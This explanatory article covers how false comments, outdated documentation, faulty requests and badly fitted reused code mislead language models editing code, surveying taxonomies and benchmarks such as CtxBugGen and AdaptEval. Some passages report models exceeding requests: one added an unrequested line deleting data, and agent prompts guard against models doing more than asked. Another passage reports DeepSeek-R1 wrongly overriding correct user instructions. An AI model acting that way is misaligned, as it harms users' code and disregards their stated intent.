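# Misleading context in code editing: how wrong comments, outdated documentation and faulty specifications affect language models

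## What a code model reads when it edits, and how that material can mislead

Code editing means changing an existing program so that it does something new or stops doing something wrong. Programmers now give much of this work to language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. A model receives the program as text, along with a request, comments, documentation and perhaps a file of notes on how the project works. It does not, by itself, run the program. Some of the text it receives may be wrong. Misleading context is anything given to a model with a coding task that is false about the code, its surroundings or what the person wants.

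Misleading comments were a problem before language models began editing code. *PEP 8*, the official style guide for Python (van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001), warns that "comments that contradict the code are worse than no comments". A comment is a note that a programmer writes in the code for other people to read. Python's syntax ignores comments, according to the *Lexical analysis* chapter of the Python documentation, so a false one can stay in a working program for years without breaking anything.

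A language model processes a comment in the same way as the line of code below it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding software, handles a prompt. The text is converted into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces more tokens, which are converted back into text.

### What goes in and what comes out

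In the simplest setup, the model gets one prompt and gives one answer. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen et al., 2025) collected requests of this kind from programmers doing their ordinary work. The programmer highlights some lines and types an instruction. The model receives the instruction and the file, sometimes with the highlighted lines and cursor position marked, and outputs the whole file with the change made. The instructions are often informal and vague. One programmer types "fix this" and another pastes only an error message, so the model has to infer the rest from the code and its comments.

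Writing out a whole file to change two lines is wasteful, and other formats require only the change. The prompt in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) contains a bug report, the relevant code and a request for edit blocks. Each block contains existing lines, copied exactly, and the lines that will replace them. A small program finds the old lines in the file, swaps in the new ones and ignores anything else the model has written. A patch, or diff, does the same job by marking lines for removal and addition. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven agents and counted eight ways of editing files. Some tolerate small copying errors in the old lines, and others require an exact and unique match. Matching determines where the edit goes but doesn't check whether the new lines are correct.

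Code contains a lot of description even without comments. Programmers give names, called identifiers, to variables, functions and other parts of a program. The computer uses these names only to tell the parts apart, so a function named `add` that subtracts will still run. But people read names as hints about meaning, so programmers put useful facts in them. For example, the tool Codex uses to run commands has a parameter called `timeout_ms`, where `ms` gives the unit, milliseconds.

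The interface of a piece of code is what other code must get right to use it, including its name, inputs and return value. A function's signature, the line that opens it, records part of the interface, and documentation usually has to supply the rest. A dependency is code from outside the project, most often a library, that the project relies on in a particular version. Its documentation is kept outside the project and may describe a different version.

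### What an agent adds

A coding agent is a language model in a loop with tools that read files, edit them and run commands. The harness is the software that supplies the model's context and carries out its tool calls. In Codex, according to Bolin, the harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message to the user. Tool output is the text a tool call returns, such as the contents of a file, search results or the error messages from a failed test.

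Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built Ark, a minimal agent for teaching. The model keeps nothing between requests, so Ark sends everything it needs each time: the standing instructions, the task, the project's instruction file, a summary of the files and searches so far, and the output of the last four steps. If the model opened a file five steps ago, the summary still lists the file, but Ark no longer sends its contents. Early versions of Ark sometimes produced patches for files the model had never opened, so Valente added a rule that the model must read a file before changing it.

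An instruction file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds a project's conventions and commands, and the harness loads it at the start of each session. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, lists the file among the contents of the context window (the limited text a model can take in at once), along with the conversation, file contents and command outputs. Anthropic explains elsewhere in its documentation that the file is loaded before the user types anything. An error in the file is therefore present from the first step of every task.

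The harness labels some of this material, but no label indicates whether the content is still true. In Codex, each message in the prompt has a role, such as developer or user, which indicates how much weight its content should have. When the model opens a file, the code and its comments come back together as one piece of tool output. Claude Code adds a note to the conversation if a file changes on disk after the model has read it, but the note doesn't cover comments that were already out of date.

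An agent's main advantage over a single prompt is that it can search for every place that uses a function, whereas some assistants see only the current file. But the search happens only if the model initiates it. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the agents they studied retrieves code with embeddings, a technique for finding passages of similar meaning. The agents rely on tools that match text, file names and code structure, so a badly chosen identifier can keep the relevant file out of the results.

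### Three things that ought to agree

Three things should agree when a model edits code: what the code does, how the surrounding text describes it, and what the person wants. The model can work out what the code does by reading it, or by running it if it has the tools. The description is already written, so the model only has to read it. The model learns what the person wants only through a specification, a statement of what the code must do, and whoever wrote it may have made a mistake.

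Take a small invented program that fetches sales reports from a server.

```python
import time

def retry_delay(attempt):
    # Time to wait before the next attempt, in seconds.
    return 500 * 2 ** attempt

def reconnect(attempt):
    time.sleep(retry_delay(attempt) / 1000)
    open_connection()

def fetch_report(name):
    return download(name)
```

The function `retry_delay` returns 500 for attempt 0 and doubles the delay with each further attempt. Its signature gives no unit, and its comment wrongly gives the unit as seconds. The delays must be in milliseconds, because `reconnect` correctly divides them by 1,000 before passing them to Python's `time.sleep`, which takes seconds. Perhaps someone switched the program from seconds to milliseconds and forgot to update the comment.

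Barbaste and colleagues found a real instance of this in OpenCode, an open-source agent. According to its description, the agent's editing tool gives an error if the model tries to edit a file without reading it first. But the tool's code does not track which files the model has read.

Suppose next that a programmer corrects the comment and copies `retry_delay` into a second project, where every caller passes delays straight to `time.sleep`. The function and its comment are now both correct, but the program waits a thousand times too long. Researchers call code that is wrong for its surroundings a context adaptation bug. *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example, in which a programmer reuses code that combines two status values with a plus sign. The new project needs a bitwise OR, which merges the binary digits of two numbers. Both operations give 3 for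 1 and 2, so the code appears to work, but for 1 and 1 the plus sign gives 2 when the project needs 1.

The request itself can also be wrong. The programmer might ask for a retry in `fetch_report` and mistakenly add, from memory, that `retry_delay` returns seconds. A model that follows the request exactly will produce the wrong pause, even if every comment in the file is accurate.

A model cannot tell from a conflict between comment and code alone which of the two to trust. If `reconnect` were not in the program, the number 500 could just as well be a mistake by someone who wanted seconds. The comment would then be the better guide to what the function should do, and the right edit would change the function.

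### Three ways to add the retry

Suppose a user makes a harmless request that `fetch_report` try up to three times in total if the server times out. An edit that follows the comment might look like this.

```python
def fetch_report(name):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return download(name)
        except TimeoutError:
            if attempt == 2:
                raise
            time.sleep(retry_delay(attempt))
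```

A reviewer who has just read the comment would see nothing odd here, but the program pauses for 500 seconds after the first failure and 1,000 after the second, 25 minutes in total. The prompt need not include the fact that `time.sleep` takes seconds, since a model can recall it from parametric memory, what it knows from training. The comment is the only false premise, and it is enough to cause the error.

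The edit that follows the code differs in its last line:

```python
            time.sleep(retry_delay(attempt) / 1000)
```

Now the two pauses add up to a second and a half. To get this result, the model needs evidence about the unit, and that evidence is in `reconnect`. A prompt that contains only `retry_delay` and `fetch_report` leaves it out. An agent can find it by searching for `retry_delay`, if the model runs the search instead of relying on the comment. Either way, the false comment stays in the file and can mislead the next reader.

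When the model reports the conflict, it writes the same code as in the second version and adds a message that `retry_delay` returns milliseconds but its comment gives seconds, so one of them needs correcting. Whether anyone sees the message depends on the format. Codex ends every turn with a message to the user, where the model can include the report. If a program discards everything outside the edit blocks, the model would have to put the warning in the code itself for the user to see it.

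Correcting the comment without asking would also help the next reader, but it may conflict with the agent's standing instructions. Barbaste and colleagues found that the prompts of six agents contain rules against going beyond the request, because models tend to do more than users ask. One such rule warns that code that looks redundant may be there for a reason. The rule seems poorly suited to a comment that is plainly false, though a model that misjudges whether the comment or the code is wrong could do real damage by "fixing" the comment.

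### Why a test can miss the error

Programmers judge an edit largely by tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the result with the expected one. Here is a plausible test for the new retry, assuming the program is in a file named `reports.py`.

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
from reports import fetch_report

@patch("reports.time.sleep")
@patch("reports.download",
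       side_effect=[TimeoutError, TimeoutError, "report"])
def test_fetch_report_retries(download, sleep):
    assert fetch_report("sales") == "report"
    assert download.call_count == 3
```

The test replaces `download` with a stand-in that fails twice and then succeeds. It also replaces `time.sleep` with one that returns immediately, a common way to keep tests fast. Both versions of the edit pass because each makes three attempts and returns the report, which is all the test checks.

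One more line, checking that the requested pauses are 0.5 and 1 second, would catch the error, but someone has to think of adding it. If that person takes the unit from the comment, the test will check for pauses of 500 and 1,000 seconds, so it will pass the wrong edit and reject the correct one. The same can happen when a model writes both the test and the edit.

An agent may also use tests to decide when to stop. Anthropic's Claude Code glossary describes a verification loop, in which the agent runs a check such as a test suite and keeps working until the check passes. With the test above, the agent would stop at the 25-minute version.

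Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models, can narrow this gap with hidden tests that the agent cannot run. Valente describes two patches by Ark that passed every visible test but were wrong. One was supposed to reject incomplete orders, but a customer record without an id still caused the wrong type of error. The other renamed a function but did not update a module that depended on the old name.

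Benchmark tests depend on someone's interpretation of what the user wanted. Chi and colleagues had experienced programmers write tests to fit the user's intent, and asked them to drop any problem that remained too ambiguous. They score models by Pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single attempt passes all the tests. A high Pass@1 is good evidence that the edits do what the tests check, but if no test measures the pause, the edit that waits 25 minutes still counts as correct.

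## How mismatches between code and its context are classified

Programmers were pasting code into the wrong surroundings long before they used language models to write code. In *Investigating Context Adaptation Bugs in Code Clones*, Mondal, Roy and colleagues (2019) named the resulting errors context adaptation bugs. They studied code clones, which are identical or nearly identical pieces of code that appear in more than one place in a program, usually because someone copied them.

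Mondal and colleagues automatically searched thousands of revisions of six open-source systems, written in Java, C and C#, for two patterns of change that suggest a programmer is repairing a badly fitted copy. Around half of the bug fixes involving clones could be repairs of this kind. Because this figure is inferred from the pattern of changes, it is better evidence that these bugs are common than of their exact number. Copying into a different file was riskier than copying within the same file, and copying newly written code was riskier than copying code from an earlier revision.

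All of those copies stayed within one project. Zhang and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the plus sign and the bitwise OR, extended the term to code from anywhere, including question-and-answer sites and AI assistants. Under their definition, the code is correct where it came from but breaks a requirement of its target context, the class, file or repository it has to fit into. They contrast this with an isolated bug, which a reader can see without looking at the surrounding code.

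### Four categories from the literature

Zhang and colleagues took their categories from existing research. They searched three databases for papers from 2008 to 2025 on code adaptation, reuse and integration, and got 1,687 results. Automatic filters for language, publication type and duplicates left 1,147. Two researchers cut these to 120 by reading titles, abstracts and keywords. They then looked through the papers and kept the 30 that dealt with reused source code and gave empirical evidence of at least one adaptation problem. They found three more by following references and citations.

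The two researchers labelled the problems in these papers and grouped the labels into themes. A third researcher then assigned the problems to the themes again, and the agreement was 0.932 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The categories are therefore easy to apply consistently. Kappa doesn't measure whether the list of categories is complete, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it may not be. For instance, it leaves out changes that make reused code run faster.

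Four of the themes depend on context. The simplified code below illustrates each one and is mostly based on failures that Zhang and colleagues describe.

Interface specification covers mismatches between the inputs or outputs of the reused code and those that the target context requires. Code from a website often has no function around it at all, so the programmer has to add one with suitable parameters and a return value. A complete function can also return the wrong thing:

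```python
# Already in the class
def delete(self, condition):
    return f"DELETE FROM {self.table} WHERE {condition};"

# Reused
def select(self, condition):
    return f"SELECT * FROM {self.table} WHERE {condition}"
```

Both methods build database commands, but the class ends its commands with a semicolon and the reused method does not.

Functionality customization is about the logic inside the code, including its constants, conditions and calculations.

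```python
# Already in the class
def spread(self, values):
    if len(values) < 2:
        return None
    return statistics.stdev(values)

# Reused
def scale(self, x, values):
    s = self.spread(values)
    if s == 0:
        return 0
    return x / s
```

In this class, `scale` crashes on a list with one value because `spread` returns `None`, and Python cannot divide by `None`. Checking for zero before dividing is good practice, and `scale` would be correct if `spread` always returned a number.

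Identifier reference, the most widely reported category with 16 of the 33 papers, covers the use of wrong names. Zhang and colleagues separate "bounded" identifiers, which the target context already defines, from "free" identifiers, which are local variables that the code creates for itself. Here is an error with a bounded identifier, in a game of Snake:

```python
# Already in the class
def eat_food(self):
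    self.length += 1
    self.score += 100

# Reused, in the method that moves the snake
if head == self.food:
    self.positions.append(head)  # should call self.eat_food()
```

The reused lines run without errors, but the score never goes up. The typical error with free identifiers is confusing two similar variables, as in `area = width * width`, where one `width` should be `height`. A reader can often spot this mistake without looking outside the function, so it fits the definition of a context adaptation bug less well.

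Dependency constraint covers libraries that the reused code needs and the target lacks, or the reverse.

```python
# Already in the class
def load_cookies(self):
    with open(self.path) as f:
        return json.load(f)

# Reused
def save_cookies(self, cookies):
    with open(self.path, "w") as f:
        for name, value in cookies.items():
            f.write(f"{name}={value}\n")
```

The class reads its file with the `json` library, but the reused method writes plain lines that `json` cannot read. Missing imports and incompatible versions also belong in this category. For example, version 2 of pandas, a Python library for data analysis, removed the method `DataFrame.append`, so older code that calls it fails in a project that has upgraded.

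The review also found five papers on reusing code without crediting its source and three on the spread of security vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues left both topics out. Failing to credit a source is mainly a legal matter of licensing and does not affect what the code does. A vulnerability is usually a flaw in the code wherever it runs, so moving the code does not create it.

The boundaries between the four categories are partly a matter of convention. To generate test cases, Zhang and colleagues wrote ten rules, each of which blanks out one kind of element, such as return statements or constants, for a model to fill in without seeing the target context. The copied `retry_delay` from the previous section returns milliseconds to callers that expect seconds. This error falls under interface specification if a rule blanks out the return statement, but under functionality customization if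 it blanks out only the number 500. Different rules sometimes produced identical bugs, and the researchers removed the duplicates.

### Sorting by cause, by knowledge and by rule

An earlier study with the same lead author, *Instruct or Interact?* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), classified a model's errors by cause. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, adapt code to fit existing Python classes. GPT-3.5 had also written this "reused" code, from only each method's name and description. The researchers found 202 defects in a sample of 200 methods.

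They put 144 of these under requirement misalignment, where the request was clear and the code did something else. One description asked a music player to return `False` when there was no previous song, but GPT-3.5 kept logic that jumps to the end of the playlist. Another 45 were context misapplication, where the model misused something in the class or its environment. This has four subtypes:

- Field misapplication (13 defects): the model misunderstood stored data. It tried to count products with `len(set(order.cart))`, but `cart` is a list of dictionaries, which Python cannot put in a set.
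- Method misapplication (11): the model called the wrong method, or misread what a method returns. In one puzzle game it treated a list of possible moves as a list of board positions.
- Environment-related misapplication (17): the model used packages that nobody had imported, methods that do not exist or outdated library functions.
- Internal context misapplication (4): the model got wrong something the code only implies, such as the columns of a database table.

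The remaining 13 defects came from unclear requirements. One description called a parameter "angle of sector" without specifying degrees or radians. This scheme is the only one for model errors discussed here that has a category for faults in the request, and that category covers only vague requirements, not false ones. The low count is weak evidence of how often everyday requests are unclear, because researchers wrote the benchmark's descriptions by hand.

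Most of the errors were in the code before GPT-3.5 adapted it. The 202 defects occurred 712 times over repeated attempts, and in 74% of those instances the model left an existing error unchanged. In 18% it tried to fix the error and failed, and in 8% it introduced a new one.

In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) classified each error by what it conflicted with. They had six models write functions for real Python projects, with ten attempts at each of 230 tasks. Of the errors they labelled, 43.5% conflicted with the task requirements, 31.9% with factual knowledge (such as the parameters that a library function accepts) and 24.6% with the project's own context.

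The distinction between general facts and project facts is useful here because a model may know a public library from training, but it can learn about a private project only from what it is given. The project conflicts divide into dependency conflicts (11.3% of all errors), such as a call to a function the project doesn't define, and environment conflicts (0.9%), such as a missing package. Non-code resource conflicts (12.4%) involve data files, settings, images and connections, which have no category of their own in the adaptation scheme. In one example, a model added a nonexistent folder named `archive` to a file path.

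Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute many of these conflicts to models not having seen the relevant part of the project. Those models were guessing rather than being misled by something they had read. The percentages also come from models that are weak by current standards, and the researchers settled disagreements over labels by discussion and did not formally measure agreement.

Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, define errors by the project rule they break. For example, every name in the code must have a definition, and any field one file reads from another must be one that the other file supplies. A program can check such rules without running the code. Mothukuri and Parizi tested their checks on 336 pieces of code written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, and on 43 public projects built with AI.

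| Structural failure | Example | Found in 336 generations | Found in 43 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol resolution | An import of a module the project does not contain | 2 | 62 |
| Phantom internal API | A call that does not match the function's real inputs | 3 | 177 |
| Dependency hallucination | A package that is undeclared or does not exist | 3 | 474 |
| Build or configuration incoherence | A required setting that no configuration file declares | 12 | 148 |
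| Resource coherence | A path to a missing file | 29 | 270 |
| Control flow coherence | Code that can never run | 0 | 16 |
| Cross-file contract violation | One file supplies `username` and another reads `user_name` | 18 | 5 |
| Security structural regression | A web page without the login check its neighbours have | 0 | 0 |

Type checkers, tests, security scanners and simple pattern searches together missed 65 of the 67 failures in the controlled test. The two columns rank the categories very differently, so neither shows which failures are common in general. The 474 dependency findings may include false alarms because the check assumes that a Python package has the same name as its import. This is wrong for some popular packages, such as PyYAML, which is imported as `yaml`.

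Mothukuri and Parizi call dependency hallucination specific to language models and say that models amplify the other seven types to varying degrees. They checked only AI-generated code, so they argue for these labels without comparing models with human programmers.

### The missing category for false text

Zhang and colleagues treat the target context as correct and look for the fault in the reused code. This works only when the context contains no errors. Suppose the class with `spread` had a comment saying that the method returns 0 for short lists. The reused `scale` would be consistent with the comment and still crash. The adaptation scheme would classify this as a wrong condition in the reused code, and it has no category for the false comment. It also has no category for an outdated instruction file, the subject of *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026).

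The structural checks mostly depend on the same assumption. For the security rule, Mothukuri and Parizi group related web addresses. If at least 90% of a group share a login check, they treat an address without it as the one in error. Their configuration check accepts a setting that appears in `.env.example`, a sample settings file, so an outdated sample could hide a real fault. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention outdated library documentation and comments that contradict code, but only as flaws in models' training data.

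*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap by distinguishing three ways in which a function and its documentation can differ. In an over-promise, the documentation describes behaviour the code lacks. In a direct mismatch, the two contradict each other, as with the comment that gives `retry_delay` in seconds. In an under-promise, the documentation leaves out something the code does. Xu and colleagues do not count this as an error because documentation is supposed to be shorter than code.

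The categories also leave open whether the code or its context is wrong, because a conflict between them doesn't show which. In the open-source project Hoppscotch, one function is documented as returning the highest index plus one, but its code returns the highest index itself. Xu and colleagues found over-promises or direct mismatches in 11% of 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects. The true share is probably higher, because they checked by hand only the functions that their tool had flagged.

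The table sets the five schemes against the three cases from the previous section.

| Scheme | Code does not fit its surroundings | Text is false about the code | Request is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: adaptation bugs | All four categories | No category | No category |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues: causes of defects | Context misapplication and some requirement misalignment | No category | Unclear requirement, for vague requests only |
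| Zhang, Wang and colleagues: hallucinations | Project context conflicts and some factual knowledge conflicts | No category; a possible cause, through training data | No category |
| Mothukuri and Parizi: structural failures | Most categories | Only declared return types that the code does not honour | No category |
| Xu and colleagues: documentation errors | No category | Over-promise and direct mismatch | No category |

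The retry that waits 25 minutes because of a false comment would get a different label in almost every row. Zhang, Yu and colleagues would probably call it method misapplication, since the model misinterpreted a return value. The closest match in the adaptation scheme is an incorrect argument, a type of functionality error. The structural checks would find nothing, because the function exists and its argument has the right type. Only the documentation scheme has a label for the false comment, but it has none for the faulty retry.

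## Whether models notice that reused code does not fit

Zhang and colleagues, who defined the four categories of context adaptation bug, also built CtxBugGen to measure how often language models catch these bugs. It produces reused code that reads well on its own but fails in the class it is meant for. The researchers then asked models to adapt that code to the class.

They first tried the idea on the status flags from earlier, where the reused code adds two values and the class needs a bitwise OR. Simplified, the method looks like this:

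```python
def add(self, states, flag):
    return states + flag    # this class needs states | flag
```

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, kept the plus sign and gave it a probability of 100%. It chose the correct operator when the researchers left a blank instead, and also when they put in a minus sign, which makes no sense for combining two values. So GPT-4o could infer the right operator from the surrounding class, and failed only when the code already contained a plausible wrong one. The method's name, `add`, probably made the plus sign more plausible.

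### How CtxBugGen plants a fault

A model given no information about where its code will run tends to write the most ordinary version, which is often wrong there. Zhang and colleagues used this tendency to produce many faults.

They started from ClassEval, a 2023 collection of Python classes with descriptions, correct solutions and tests. Deleting a whole method and asking a model to rewrite it blind gave results that strayed too far. For example, a model might write code that really sends an email when the class only simulates sending one. So the researchers kept most of each method and blanked out a few elements at a time, following ten rules:

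- **Interface:** the parameter list, or all return statements.
- **Functionality:** all constants of one type (such as every integer), all operators, the right-hand side of one assignment, one condition, or one function call.
- **Identifiers:** all names that the class already defines, or all local variables after their first declaration.
- **Dependencies:** every use of an outside library.

Several rules blank out every instance at once because a single blank is easy to guess from the instances left visible. For example, if one line of a method returns `False`, the missing line probably returns `True`.

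The rules turned 410 methods into 3,527 pieces of code with blanks. Models might have seen ClassEval's answers in training, so the researchers also renamed identifiers, such as changing `state` to `var_0`. GPT-4o and three Chinese models from 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Kimi-K2) then filled in the blanks. The prompt included the method's description and the code around the blanks, but not the class. For dependencies, it also banned the libraries that the correct solution uses.

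Some answers were correct by luck. To find the faulty ones, Zhang and colleagues restored the original names, put each answer into its class and ran the tests. A failed test could also mean that the model had broken something elsewhere in the method, so they converted the answer and the correct solution into syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest inside each other, and checked that the two differed at the blanks. They then removed empty answers and duplicates.

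Two people checked a sample of 348 snippets and judged 90.8% to be both plausible and faulty in the intended place. Most of the others contained an isolated bug.

This left 3,683 snippets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 3,683 bugs, but according to their table the snippets contain 6,665 bugs, because some rules change many places in one method. The snippets are also less varied than the total suggests, because there are about nine versions of each method.

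### Blanks and ordinary bugs for comparison

The same four models then tried to adapt the faulty snippets. Each prompt contained the description, the snippet and the class, and each model had one attempt. Every model worked on the faults that all four had produced.

Zhang and colleagues scored the results by Pass@1 and by resolution rate, the share of planted faults that the model replaces with exactly the reference code. Pass@1 applies to a whole snippet, so a model that fixes three of four faults gets no credit, while the resolution rate counts those three fixes.

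A low score on either measure could simply mean that the tasks are hard, so the researchers needed something to compare it with. They made one set of snippets with blanks in place of the faults, and another with isolated bugs in the same places. Their example is a card game in which the player gets four numbers and has to make 24. The reused code, again simplified, deals five:

```python
def deal(self):
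    self.nums = [random.randint(1, 9) for _ in range(5)]
    assert len(self.nums) == 5
```

This method is internally consistent, since it deals five numbers and checks that there are five. One comparison version leaves both fives blank, and another deals three numbers but still checks for five, which is inconsistent. The models got both comparison versions right but failed on the version above.

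Blanks aren't an entirely fair comparison because they show the model where to work, which isolated bugs don't. To make isolated bugs, the researchers marked the relevant place in the correct solution, asked models to put a bug there and filtered the results as before. This produced 1,895 snippets. In a check of 320, 92.8% were wrong by themselves and in the right place. The researchers compared results only where they had both kinds of bug.

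### Which faults the models fixed

Kimi-K2 did best overall, with a Pass@1 of 55.93% and a resolution rate of 52.47%. The other three models were within two percentage points of it on both measures. The table gives the best model's score in each category. The last two columns give the average relative change in Pass@1, so a drop from 50% to 40% would appear as −20%.

| Category | Snippets | Individual faults | Best Pass@1 | Best resolution rate | Change from blanks | Change from isolated bugs |
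|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 964 | 1,164 | 69.40% | 67.95% | −11.52% | +1.49% |
| Functionality | 1,449 | 1,960 | 36.65% | 27.24% | −34.99% | −16.83% |
| Identifiers | 1,086 | 3,057 | 70.26% | 63.95% | −21.60% | −7.73% |
| Dependencies | 184 | 484 | 56.52% | 56.61% | −28.35% | −11.13% |
| All | 3,683 | 6,665 | 55.93% | 52.47% | −23.16% | −9.56% |

Functionality was by far the hardest category. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can often fix an interface or a name by following patterns in the text of the class, but has to work out what the code must do before it can fix a wrong condition or constant. The overall resolution rate understates this difficulty, because almost half of the individual faults involve identifiers, which models handle fairly well.

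Average Pass@1 was about 71% with blanks and 54% with the planted faults. The models therefore failed on 29% of the snippets, and on more than 40% for functionality, even when the code contained nothing misleading. The planted faults clearly did harm, but they account for only about a third of the failures, and that share includes any help the models got from seeing where the blanks were.

This comparison may also slightly overstate the usual harm. Its scores match those each model got on faults it had produced itself, which were a little harder than average for every model.

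Pass@1 is only four to six percentage points lower for context-dependent faults than for isolated bugs, while the resolution rate is 15 to 18 points lower. Models repaired many more of the individual isolated bugs, but they often left at least one in a snippet, so it still failed its tests. The Pass@1 difference is more relevant to anyone who needs working code. It suggests that context-dependent faults are somewhat harder than ordinary bugs, and clearly harder only for functionality.

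The result is slightly reversed for interfaces. Models asked to plant an isolated bug in an interface often added an unused parameter. This doesn't change what the code does, so the models doing the repairs tended to leave it in.

### Copying the fault

Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,250 failures and had four people label what the model had done. In nearly 60% of cases, the model copied the fault into its answer unchanged. In up to 30%, depending on the model, it changed the faulty code but did not repair it. In up to 10%, it repaired the fault but broke something else. One model correctly replaced an undefined variable with an attribute of the class, then added an unrequested line that deleted an entry whenever its value was zero or less.

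The examples of the four categories in the previous section come from these failures. Kimi-K2 left out the semicolon and made the mistake in the Snake game, Qwen3-Coder-Plus missed the problem with the standard deviation, and GPT-4o saved the cookies in the wrong format.

Wrong conditions made up 30% of the functionality failures, more than any other type. Over half of the identifier failures involved ignoring something the class already provided.

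The models gave the faulty text an average probability of 0.983 per token. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models considered the code correct. But a model copying a passage usually gives each token a high probability whether or not the passage is correct, so the number is weak evidence that the models judged the code.

Better evidence comes from 50 cases in which the researchers asked the model to explain its changes. In 49, the model showed no sign of having found the fault. In the standard deviation case, it wrote, "No adaptations have been made because the provided code is correct". In the remaining case, the model found the fault and fixed it, perhaps because writing the explanation led it to check the code more carefully. Explanations don't always show how a model reached its answer, but none of these suggests that the model saw a fault it couldn't fix.

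### Faults from the same model

Each of the four models also ranked last on the faults it had produced itself. If rankings were random, each model would have a one in four chance of ranking last, so the chance for all four is 1 in 256, which matches the researchers' p-value of 0.0039. They suggest that a model treats its own wording as more plausible than another model's.

The effect is real on this test but very small. The ranking adjusts for each model's general ability. In the raw scores, only DeepSeek-V3 came last on its own faults. On their own faults, GPT-4o scored 1.6 percentage points below its average over all four sets, and Kimi-K2 scored 0.1 points below its average. Having a different model adapt the code would have made little difference here.

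*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) reports a seemingly similar but much larger effect. Tsui took errors in arithmetic and mathematical reasoning and presented each one either as something the user had written or as part of the model's own answer. Across 14 open models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. He suggests that models respond differently to text in the user's turn and text in their own. That can't explain the CtxBugGen result, because the reused code was always in the prompt, whichever model had written it. The difference may matter more for a coding agent, which has its own earlier edits in its context as it works.

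### What the models had to go on

Zhang and colleagues removed from each class the method that the model had to adapt, along with every method that calls it. This makes sense for code that is new to a project, because nothing calls it yet, but it removes some of the best evidence about what the code should return. In the earlier `retry_delay` example, a reader can tell that the new project needs seconds because the callers pass the result straight to `time.sleep`. Without those callers, even a careful programmer would have to rely on the description. A model that edits code already in use would normally have more evidence.

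The researchers also disguised the identifiers in the prompts for the main test, again to guard against memorised answers. If these included method names, Kimi-K2's prompt would have contained a meaningless label instead of `eat_food`, which would help explain the model's mistake with the snake.

Exact matching can also count a correct fix as a failure. If the reference solution for the standard deviation is `if s is None or s == 0` and a model writes `if not s`, the model has fixed the fault and the code passes its tests, but the fault still counts as unresolved in the resolution rate. For functionality, the resolution rate is about nine points below Pass@1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to snippets with several connected faults, where missing one can spoil the rest. Valid alternative fixes could produce the same gap, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

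Other research suggests that such alternatives are common. In *AdaptAgent*, Rong, Dhulipala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o adapt Java code from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow to real projects. Their system's adaptations that passed every test had an average textual similarity of only 0.62 to the developers' own versions, where 1 means identical. Many of them added checks or error handling that the developers had left out. Pass@1 is therefore the more reliable of CtxBugGen's two scores, at least where the tests are thorough.

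Each task is a single Python class, with one prompt and one answer. The experiment does not show how a coding agent would do if it could search a whole project and run the tests. Many of these faults make a test fail, so an agent with good tests would at least find out that something was wrong.

### Changes that programmers really made

CtxBugGen's faults are artificial. For a companion benchmark, *AdaptEval*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) collected real cases of reuse. They searched GitHub for Python functions with a link to a Stack Overflow post, and matched each function to the code in the post. After cleaning the data, they had 164 tasks with 523 separate changes. They described each change and wrote tests for each whole function and each change, which took about 550 hours of work.

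They gave the models three levels of instruction. The most detailed level spells out every change, such as adding a parameter named `chunk_size` with a default value of `None`. The middle level is a one-sentence summary. At the lowest level, the model gets no requirements and has to infer the changes from the rest of the file. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of tasks solved in one attempt. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

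| Instructions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change spelled out | 59.15% | 59.76% | 60.98% |
| One-sentence summary | 20.73% | 20.12% | 23.78% |
| None | 12.19% | 19.51% | 15.85% |

The steep drop partly shows that models can carry out changes but can't tell which ones are needed. However, many of the changes were matters of choice. In one task, the developer wanted a function to return two extra values, which the surrounding code would not necessarily reveal. The tests accept only what the developer did, so the scores without instructions don't separate failing to notice a mismatch from failing to guess what the developer wanted.

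DeepSeek-R1 used some subtle clues. In one task it had to adapt a function that calculates a compass bearing. It named the function `headingBetween` because another method in the class already called `self.headingBetween`, which didn't exist yet. CtxBugGen removes this kind of clue. DeepSeek-R1 even made a larger share of the individual changes correctly with no instructions (32.50%) than with the summary (21.99%), apparently because the rest of the file contained more information about names and signatures than the summary did.

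A model that never questions its input will copy faults, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sometimes questioned input that was fine. It failed on 22 changes that GPT-4o got right, and in 14 of those cases it openly doubted the instructions. In one of them it decided that "maybe the user made a mistake" and returned the wrong values, although the user had not made a mistake.

The order of difficulty matches that in CtxBugGen. When every change was spelled out, six models without extended reasoning did best on changes to a method's signature and worst on changes to its logic, with an average gap of 20 percentage points. The models did not have to notice which changes were needed, so logic must be hard for other reasons as well. The agreement is only suggestive because the two benchmarks come from the same research group and use different categories.

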